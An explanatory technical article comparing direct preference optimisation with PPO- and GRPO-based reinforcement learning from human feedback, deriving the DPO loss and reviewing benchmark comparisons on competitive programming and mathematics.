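# Direct preference optimisation versus reinforcement learning from human feedback on complex reasoning

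## How reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then generates answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind that the network scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which a group at Stanford University published in 2023, learns from the same kind of comparisons without the separate network and without generating answers during training. It takes less computation and is easier to run, and in its first tests, on summaries and short dialogues, it did at least as well as RLHF.

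DPO has a worse record on mathematics and competitive programming. Several studies found that it improved models less than reinforcement learning did, and in some of them it left the model weaker than before. The cause is hard to isolate because RLHF has several components and DPO removes most of them at once.

### Imitation and preference pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action.

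Most later work follows the stages that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied to OpenAI's GPT-3. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which GPT-3 learned to imitate answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. A frozen copy of the resulting model later serves as the reference model, and further training should keep the model fairly close to it.

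SFT shows the model only good answers, whereas preference data pair better answers with worse ones. Labelers worked from about 33,000 prompts and ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a chosen answer, y_w (w for "win"), and a rejected answer, y_l (l for "lose"). The labels are noisy because labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

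### The reward model

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. It supposes that every answer has a hidden quality r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their qualities:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

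Here exp is the exponential function, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal quality, each wins half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

The reward model is a network that estimates r. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a 6-billion-parameter SFT model, whose output layer they replaced with one that produces a single number. Training minimises the loss

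L = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

where E stands for the average over the preference pairs. A pair costs 0.31 if the reward model puts the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it puts it one point below. Only the difference enters the formula. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt therefore changes nothing, a freedom on which the derivation of DPO depends.

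In one test, such reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers whose judgements they had been trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labelers. That is close to the rate at which labelers agree with each other. But this training does not ensure that the score reflects correctness. A labeler who cannot follow a long calculation may well prefer an incorrect one, and the reward model will learn that preference.

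### The objective: reward minus a penalty for drifting

The final stage trains the policy to earn high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, write the goal as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation E is the average over prompts x from a dataset and answers y that the policy π generates. The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model π_ref. It is the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two models agree. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. An answer that training has made ten times as probable as it was under the reference model adds a penalty of 2.3β.

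Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, so a policy that produces very different answers can get high scores for bad text. The policy could also end up producing only a single high-scoring answer.

Unlike imitation of a fixed dataset, the objective averages over answers sampled from the current policy, known as on-policy samples. As the policy changes, so do its answers, and the reward model scores the new answers, including any new mistakes in them. DPO starts from the same objective and rewrites it algebraically as a loss on stored preference pairs.

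### How PPO updates the policy

The classic algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO is used to train a language model, the policy generates a batch of answers and the reward model scores them. PPO then estimates an advantage A for each token, which is how much better that token was than the policy's average choice at that point. Each update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. After a few updates, the policy generates a new batch and the process repeats.

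Making several updates on one batch saves computation, but it can push the policy too far on thin evidence. PPO limits the damage by clipping. Let ρ be a token's probability under the policy now, divided by its probability when the policy generated the batch. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip holds ρ between its two bounds and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage. Once its probability reaches 0.12, raising it further earns nothing. With a negative advantage the incentive to lower it stops at 0.08. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Clipping removes the reward for moving too far, though it does not forbid the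 move, as Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, points out. RLHF therefore keeps the KL penalty as well, usually by subtracting it from the reward at every token.

### What the critic does

The reward arrives only when the answer is complete, yet PPO needs an advantage for each token. Working out which steps caused the final success or failure is the problem of credit assignment. PPO handles it with a critic, also called a value model: a further network that predicts, partway through an answer, the reward that the finished answer will get. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the prediction V is simply the chance of success from that point on. The advantage of a step is then

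A = reward received at the step + V(after the step) − V(before the step)

Take a five-step solution to a mathematics problem that the policy solves a quarter of the time. Leaving the KL penalty aside, an accurate critic would produce these figures:

| Step | V before | V after | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Finds a useful substitution | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0 | +0.35 |
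| 3. Carries it out correctly | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Makes a sign error | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.55 |
| 5. States a wrong answer | 0.05 | 0 (end) | 0 | −0.05 |

The solution fails, but training still makes the substitution in step 2 more probable, and step 4 receives most of the negative advantage. The advantages add up to −0.25, which is the final reward of 0 minus the 0.25 that the critic predicted at the start. The critic's later predictions affect only how this total is divided among the steps. In practice, PPO often blends the step-to-step differences over several later steps, a technique called generalised advantage estimation.

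A few steps in a solution tend to decide whether it succeeds. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) estimated the chance of success before and after each step on problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and found that most steps hardly changed it. A method that treats all tokens alike therefore spreads its updates over many that made no difference.

The critic learns its predictions during the same training run. Its loss is the squared difference between its prediction at each point and the reward the answer finally received. Ouyang and colleagues initialised their critic from the reward model.

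### GRPO: an average in place of the critic

A critic takes a lot of memory and compute because it is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to make accurate at every earlier token when only the last token receives a reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave these reasons for replacing the critic. Its method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

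Suppose the policy generates eight answers, two of them correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. If the five-step solution above were one of the six wrong answers, its useful substitution would get −0.25, the same as its sign error. Neither GRPO nor DPO has a critic. GRPO's group average estimates the chance of success, as Kazemnejad and colleagues note, but only at the start of the answer.

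GRPO calculates an answer's advantage only by comparing it with other answers to the same prompt, so it usually needs many samples per prompt, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *DeepSeekMath* used 64. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. DPO can't use these prompts either when its pairs come from the model's own answers, because each pair needs one right answer and one wrong answer.

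The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example this is 0.43, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) showed that this division distorts training by giving some questions more weight than others. It multiplies the advantages by 3.0 when one answer in eight is correct, but only by 2.0 when four are. Very easy and very hard questions therefore gain weight relative to those the model answers correctly about half the time, which is where "the real information is", according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). Dividing by the length of each answer causes a second distortion, because a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens then receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens does. Many later versions drop one or both divisions.

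If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, its advantage differs only by a constant factor from that of an older method, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves this, and the factor is 8/7 for a group of eight answers.

### Rewards from people and rewards from checks

PPO and GRPO work with any source of reward. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with test cases, a short program can score the response. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this method. The method keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a verification function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and 0 for any other.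 Most systems of this kind train with GRPO, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025).

Strictly speaking, this is no longer RLHF, since no person gives feedback. The literature comparing RLHF with DPO doesn't always use the term so strictly. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) present *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* as a study of RLHF, and they use human preferences for dialogue. For code, however, their PPO reward is 10 if a program passes every test case and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeekMath* is a mixed case because it used a reward model, but one trained on labels that came from checking the final answers.

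Verifiable rewards can also supply DPO's preference pairs, with a correct answer as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. When both methods get their signal from test cases or answer matching, neither uses a learned reward model, so the lack of one cannot explain why DPO does worse. Reinforcement learning still differs from DPO in that setting because it can check new answers as the policy produces them.

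Automatic checks also have weaknesses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, needed special software to recognise that 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer. They removed proofs from their training problems because matching a final answer cannot verify an argument. They also removed multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the option without useful reasoning. Even on the remaining problems, a check of the final answer will pass a solution that reached it by luck.

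### Complex reasoning and how to score it

Kazemnejad and colleagues describe complex reasoning tasks as ones that require "executing several complex steps before receiving any reward". For comparing DPO with reinforcement learning, the relevant tasks are those with many steps, where one error can spoil the result and the check comes at the end. The usual tests in mathematics are GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the harder MATH. In programming they include APPS and CodeContests, both collections of competitive programming problems. Summaries and conversation are not complex reasoning in this sense, since a reply with one weak sentence can still be good.

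Studies of mathematics mostly report accuracy, the share of problems that the model answers correctly. Studies of code more often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. Generating exactly k programs per problem gives an unsteady figure. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead generate a larger number n, count the c correct ones and compute

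pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k programs that contain no correct one. With 50 correct programs out of 200, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.95.

What a pass@k score measures depends on k, the number of attempts the model gets at each problem. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of their 164 problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. Training can raise pass@1, which measures how reliably a model solves a problem, without changing pass@100, which measures whether the model can solve it at all in a hundred attempts.

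A high pass@k is also useful only if someone can pick out the working program, and in a programming contest nobody can see the hidden tests. For CodeContests, Xu and colleagues therefore report a stricter measure, 10@1k. The model writes 1,000 programs per problem, which are filtered using the public examples in the problem statement, and only ten are run on the hidden tests.

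## How DPO does without a reward model and a critic

PPO searches for the best policy by generating answers and adjusting the policy according to their scores. In theory, the RLHF objective also has an exact solution, a formula that gives the best policy for any reward and reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used this formula in reverse to show that every policy is the best one for some reward. They could therefore train the policy as if it were the reward model, on the same preference pairs and with the same kind of loss.

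### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt x, the objective is the average, over the policy's own answers, of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise, the average of

log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β = log{π(y | x) / [π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)]}

The denominator on the right is the reference model's probability for the answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products do not add up to 1 over all answers, so they are not yet probabilities. Their sum, Z(x), is called the partition function, and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

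π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise then becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The term log Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*.

Suppose the reference model solves a mathematics problem a quarter of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 2.72 before rescaling, and the best policy solves the problem 48% of the time. With β = 0.5 it solves it 71% of the time, and with β = 0.1 more than 99.9%. An answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

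This example is easy because the answers fall into two groups. In general, Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. Even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation, which made the formula hard to use in practice, as Rafailov and colleagues note.

### From the formula to a loss on pairs

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

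r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The troublesome term now depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of the two language models. DPO puts the trainable policy π in place of π* and adjusts it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The loss is

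L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])]

This is the reward model's loss with a different score, β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], called the implicit reward. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more probable than it was under the reference model. In the textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert notes that DPO does learn a reward model, which is the language model itself, and that people often misunderstand this.

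Here is one pair with β = 0.1. The figures are natural logarithms of the probability of a whole answer, which is tiny for any text longer than a few words.

| Answer | Reference model | Policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −39 | +1 | +0.1 |
| Rejected | −42 | −45 | −3 | −0.3 |

The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.4, so the modelled chance that a person prefers the chosen answer is σ(0.4), or about 0.60, and the loss is −log 0.60, or about 0.51. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is 0, the modelled chance is 0.50 and the loss is 0.69. Most of the improvement comes from the rejected answer becoming a twentieth as probable as it was. Policy values of −41 and −47 would give the same loss, although the chosen answer would have become less probable.

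### What each update does

The gradient of the loss shows the direction in which training moves the policy. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, it is

∇L_DPO = −β E[σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · (∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x))]

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket on the right pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong preference. In the example the weight is 0.40. It would be 0.60 if the policy favoured the rejected answer by the same margin, and 0.05 if it favoured the chosen answer by a margin of 3. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect on training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

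The constant β determines how far the policy must move to fit a given preference. A modelled preference of 90% needs a margin of 2.2, so the log-probability ratios of the two answers must differ by 22 when β = 0.1, but by only 4.4 when β = 0.5. According to Lambert's *Lecture 6*, the dataset and β together fix in advance how far a DPO policy should end up from the reference model, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy's path is determined from one fresh batch to the next.

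An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so every token receives the same weight. If the five-step solution from the previous section were the rejected answer, DPO would penalise its useful substitution with the same weight as its sign error. The one exception is an opening that both answers share word for word, because its terms in the two sums cancel.

The DPO loss takes about four lines of code. Each update needs only the probabilities of two stored answers under the model being trained and the reference model. Computing the reference model's probabilities once, before training starts, halves peak memory, according to Lambert.

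### Conditions for matching RLHF

The proof that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy requires three conditions. First, the preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model, or the Plackett-Luce model, which extends it to rankings of several answers. Second, the policy must be able to express the optimum, π*. Rafailov and colleagues derive π* by searching over all possible probability distributions, but a real network can represent only some of them. Third, the reference model must give every answer a probability above zero. Every reward function then has an equivalent implicit reward, so using the policy as the reward model loses no generality.

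The preference data must also cover the answers that the policy might learn to give. PPO applies its KL penalty to whatever the policy generates, but the DPO loss compares the policy with the reference model only on answers in the dataset. Xu and colleagues attribute misjudged rewards in both methods to preference data with narrow coverage.

Even where these conditions hold, the equivalence applies only to the end point of training. Lanchantin and colleagues observe that a given fall in DPO's loss is not theoretically guaranteed to raise expected reward.

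### The tests in the original paper

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three kinds of writing. In the first, GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and also served as the true reward, so they could plot reward against KL divergence. Across 22 training runs with several methods, DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with versions of PPO that received the classifier's score directly.

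The second task was summarising Reddit posts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. With each method at its best sampling setting, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%. Human judges who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model was trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

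The third task, single replies in a dialogue, had no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or sampling setting at which it outperformed Pythia-2.8B, the base model for their own DPO training. As a rough substitute for PPO, they used the best of 128 sampled replies, as scored by a learned reward model, and DPO matched or beat it.

These are good results for a method with almost no tuning, but none of the tests involved multi-step reasoning or automatically checked whether an answer was correct. A policy can improve a review, a summary or a reply by shifting its tone or emphasis, without having to get a long chain of steps right. The paper left open how well DPO generalises beyond its training data and whether it scales past 6 billion parameters.

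### What DPO removes besides the critic

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that DPO needs no reward-model training stage, no slow generation of answers during training, and no critic. They add that static data may limit exploration and so make training less effective. For a reasoning task, each of these three omissions may have a drawback.

DPO trains on stored preference pairs and does not sample new answers from the policy, so the policy never trains on its current mistakes. The pairs may show errors the policy no longer makes, or errors typical of another model. DPO also has no separate scorer to evaluate new answers. Its implicit reward can in principle score any text, but ordinary DPO computes it only for the stored pairs.

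DPO also cannot use prompts without labelled answers, because it needs a ready-made pair of answers for each prompt. PPO can train on any prompt whose answers the scorer can judge. The difference may be large in mathematics, where PPO needs only a problem with a known final answer, even if nobody has collected solutions to it. But extra prompts do not always help. In the summarisation test, DPO did better than PPO even though PPO trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts.

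DPO drops these components together, but other methods drop or restore some of them:

| Method | Critic | Source of training answers | Scorer for new answers | Prompts without stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Current policy, or a slightly older copy | Yes | Usable |
| GRPO | No | Current policy, or a slightly older copy | Yes | Usable |
| Online DPO | No | Current policy | Yes | Usable |
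| Iterative DPO | No | Model from the previous round | Yes, between rounds | Usable |
| Offline DPO | No | Fixed dataset | No | Not usable |

The explanations for DPO's weaker results on reasoning therefore predict different outcomes. If DPO does worse because it lacks a critic, GRPO should fall behind PPO, and online DPO should do no better than GRPO. If the cause is stale samples, online DPO should close most of the gap. If the cause is the DPO loss itself, online DPO should do worse than GRPO even when both learn from the same fresh answers and scores. Most of the later evidence bears on one of these comparisons.

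A scorer can label a fixed dataset once, without any fresh sampling, but DPO cannot use fresh samples until something has labelled them. Experiments that move from offline to online DPO therefore usually restore the scorer and the extra prompts along with the fresh samples.

### Offline, iterative, semi-online and online DPO

The DPO loss can take preference pairs from any source, so they can be generated on any schedule. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the schedule by s, the number of training updates between each transfer of the latest weights to the model that generates answers. Offline DPO never transfers new weights, so s is infinite. Online DPO transfers them after every update, so s = 1. The semi-online runs in their paper use values of 5, 10 and 100. Between transfers, many machines can generate answers in parallel without waiting for new weights.

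Iterative DPO refreshes its preference pairs less often, typically after a full pass through the data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) describes a typical method, in which the current model writes eight answers to each prompt, a reward function scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the next preference pair. For mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues instead pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random.

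*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) applies iterative DPO to problems that require written reasoning. In each round, the model writes several solutions to every problem, each with a final answer, and the next model trains on pairs of these solutions. The loss has an extra term that directly raises the probability of the chosen solution, so the method is not pure DPO.

In online training, answers have to be scored as fast as training proceeds, which usually rules out human scorers. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, in which the current policy writes two answers and another language model picks the better one.

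A method that refreshes the answers can also refresh the reference model, and Lanchantin and colleagues try both refreshing it and keeping it fixed. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* uses each round's starting model as the new reference, which changes the objective. If every round reached its exact optimum for the same reward, two rounds at β = 1 would give the same policy as one round at β = 0.5. In the earlier example, the success rate would rise from 25% to 48% and then to 71%. The penalty still limits how far the model moves in each round, but it no longer limits the total distance from the original model. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) also warns that if noisy preferences distort one round's model, the distortion passes into the next round's objective and may grow.

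### The token-level reading of the implicit reward

None of these schedules restores the critic. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO may learn some of what a critic would provide. The original derivation of DPO treats a whole answer as one action with one reward. But the implicit reward of an answer is also a sum over its tokens, where each token contributes β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

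They prove that for the optimal policy these contributions have a precise meaning. If s is the text so far, a the next token and s′ the text after adding it, then

β log[π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

The right-hand side has the same form as PPO's advantage, with V* in place of the critic's prediction. V* differs from that prediction because it measures what the best policy could achieve from that point after subtracting the KL penalty. At the start of an answer, V* equals β log Z(x), the term that cancelled from the loss. The paper's title refers to the Q-function, which is the expected total future reward after a particular action. In this reading, the scores that a language model assigns to possible next tokens are a Q-function for some reward.

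Suppose the reference model has the chances of success listed in the previous section's table for the five-step solution, and β = 1. The optimal policy would then give the useful substitution an implicit reward of +0.35, the sign error −0.63 and the wrong final line −0.08, with 0 for the other two steps. The critic's advantages for the same three steps were +0.35, −0.55 and −0.05. A perfectly trained DPO policy would thus divide credit among the steps almost as an accurate critic does, although its training labels apply only to whole answers.

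This is consistent with the equal weights in the gradient. DPO cannot identify the faulty step from a single pair. Over many pairs, however, a useful step should appear more often in chosen answers and a harmful one in rejected answers, so the opposing updates can gradually separate them. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that how close the result comes to the true advantages depends on the training data. Long solutions to varied problems may rarely repeat a step in a recognisable form, which would make this learning slow.

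Their evidence that it happens at all is a handful of examples. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on Reddit summaries, then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and inserted two errors, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The implicit reward changed mainly at the tokens containing the two errors.

*From r to Q\*: Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function* also tested whether the policy's probabilities can guide a search for better answers. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step, instead of one, improved the win rate by 10–15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which suggests that the search was exploiting flaws in the learned reward.

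These results make it plausible that DPO can assign credit in summaries, where a model can detect a false salary by comparing it with the post. The experiments did not test whether a model can also find a sign error, which requires following the algebra. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues call for larger studies and say that whether DPO performs better than methods with a separate reward function remains "largely an open or empirical question".

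## Direct comparisons of DPO and PPO on code and mathematics

The simplest way to compare DPO and PPO is to train copies of one starting model with each and give them the same tests. The best-known comparisons of this kind on code and mathematics date from 2024. Newer models have long since surpassed those scores, but the differences between the methods are still useful evidence because the compared runs started from the same weights.

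### Competitive programming with Code Llama

Xu and colleagues used the 7, 13 and 34 billion parameter versions of Code Llama, a family of programming models from Meta. They fine-tuned each model on example solutions (SFT), then trained it further with either DPO or PPO. The problems came from APPS, which has introductory, interview and competition levels, and from the harder CodeContests. On APPS, the same test cases supplied PPO's reward and DPO's labels, so neither method used a learned reward model.

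APPS contains no preference pairs, so Xu and colleagues had the base model write five programs for each problem and ran the tests on them. When all five failed, as happened on many problems, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer. They call this method iterative DPO, although they describe generating programs only with the base model and give no number of rounds.

For CodeContests they also tried offline DPO, using the correct and incorrect programs that come with the dataset. The 34-billion-parameter model gave these results:

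| Method | APPS introductory (pass@5) | APPS interview (pass@5) | APPS competition (pass@5) | CodeContests test set (10@1k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| Offline DPO | – | – | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

PPO more than doubled the SFT model's score on the competition problems. Iterative DPO lowered the score at all three levels of APPS and cut the number of CodeContests problems the model solved to about a fifth. After one pass through the training data with offline DPO, the model wrote many meaningless fragments of code and solved no problems. PPO's score of 22.4% was a record at the time, ahead of the 16.4% reached by DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode.

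DPO also trailed PPO on dialogue in this study, but there it still improved the model, whereas it made the programming models worse. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on human preferences between assistant replies and scored the results with a reward model not used in training. The SFT model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. When people compared replies directly, they preferred PPO's 45% of the time and DPO's 29%, with the rest tied.

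PPO's advantage over SFT on APPS depended on model size. At 13 billion parameters, PPO raised the introductory score from 33.7% to 36.4% and the competition score from 3.6% to 4.6%. At 7 billion, it scored slightly below SFT on all three levels, with 29.4%, 7.6% and 2.4% against 30.0%, 7.8% and 2.8%. One plausible reason is that a weak model writes few correct programs, which leaves little for the reward to reinforce, though Xu and colleagues did not test this. Iterative DPO scored below PPO at every size and level, and at 7 billion parameters it reached only 20.9%, 3.4% and 1.3%.

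### How much depended on tuning PPO

PPO needed considerable tuning to reach these results. Baseline PPO cut the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, far below iterative DPO's 34.2%. Xu and colleagues fixed this with three changes, and the table shows the results as each is added. The dialogue column shows the 7-billion-parameter model's reward score.

| Version | Introductory | Interview | Competition | CodeContests (pass@1k) | Dialogue |
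|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, before PPO | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% | 0.532 |
| Baseline PPO | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 0.706 |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% | 0.716 |
| + large batches | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% | 0.716 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% | 0.718 |

Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The size of an update then depends less on the scale of the rewards. This change alone returned the introductory score roughly to its starting level.

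The baseline used batches of 64 programs, and the final experiments normally used 512. Larger batches help because correct programs are rare on hard problems. If 4% of programs pass, a batch of 64 contains two or three successes on average, and some batches contain none. A batch of 512 contains about 20, which makes each update much less noisy.

The last change moves the reference model slowly toward the policy. After each step, the reference weights become a weighted average of their old values and the policy's current weights (an exponential moving average). As in iterative DPO with a refreshed reference, the KL penalty no longer ties the policy to the original SFT model. Xu and colleagues reason that a fixed reference can hold the policy too close to its starting point on hard tasks. This change added 3.4 points on interview problems.

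On dialogue, the same three changes raised the score only from 0.706 to 0.718. Someone who tuned PPO on dialogue alone could easily keep settings that make it perform very poorly on code, and then conclude that DPO is better for programming.

The opposite worry is that DPO was tuned and trained less thoroughly than PPO. Xu and colleagues tried several batch sizes for DPO and reported the best result, but they used only one learning rate. On code, they trained DPO for a single epoch because it was already making the model worse, whereas they trained PPO for 16 epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. They also varied β on APPS with the 13-billion-parameter model. DPO averaged 12.6%, 12.0% and 12.3% at β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, while PPO ranged from 14.1% to 15.1%. The SFT model averages about 12.7% when the three difficulty levels are weighted by their number of problems,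 so DPO did not improve on it at any β tested.

The starting model mattered far more. DPO averaged 0.24% on APPS when it started from the pretrained 13-billion-parameter Code Llama, without SFT, and 12.8% when it started from the SFT model. PPO averaged 13.8% and 15.1% from the same two starting points. Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO suffers more than PPO when the preference data differ from what the model itself would write, and they give a theoretical argument for this. The result also suggests caution about DPO's 0.0% on CodeContests. That model produced meaningless fragments after one epoch, which means its training broke down, so the score is poor evidence of how far a well-run DPO would fall short.

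### The same preference data for both methods

Ivison and colleagues compared DPO and PPO using general preference data instead of test cases. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and used five preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained one model with DPO on the preference pairs. They also trained a reward model on the same pairs and used it to run PPO on the same prompts.

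The reasoning score averages results on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed collection of difficult tasks. The coding score is pass@10 on two sets of short programming exercises, which are much easier than contest problems.

| Preference data | Reasoning, DPO | Reasoning, PPO | Coding, DPO | Coding, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 47.8 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| StackExchange | 47.8 | 47.8 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
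| Chatbot Arena | 50.2 | 49.2 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.6 | 48.6 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Nectar | 45.8 | 51.2 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 50.9 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

PPO led DPO by an average of 1.3 points on reasoning and 2.9 on coding. The coding lead was more consistent, with PPO beating both DPO and the SFT model with each of the five datasets, while DPO fell below the SFT model with three. Without the Nectar dataset, the reasoning lead shrinks to 0.3 points. DPO's reasoning score also varied by 5.1 points across datasets, about four times the average gap between the methods.

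Across all the benchmarks, PPO led DPO by a statistically significant 0.7 points, but it did worse on truthfulness, by 2.5 points. Ivison and colleagues tuned both methods in pilot runs, which included three learning rates and three values of β for DPO, so unequal tuning is less of a concern than in the programming study. PPO settings also carry over poorly between tasks. As in the programming study, they normalised advantages, but their PPO worked with batches of 64, and training for more than one epoch sometimes made it collapse.

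With a 13-billion-parameter policy and reward model, PPO took three days to train on UltraFeedback, plus about ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. Generating answers accounted for more than 95% of PPO's training time.

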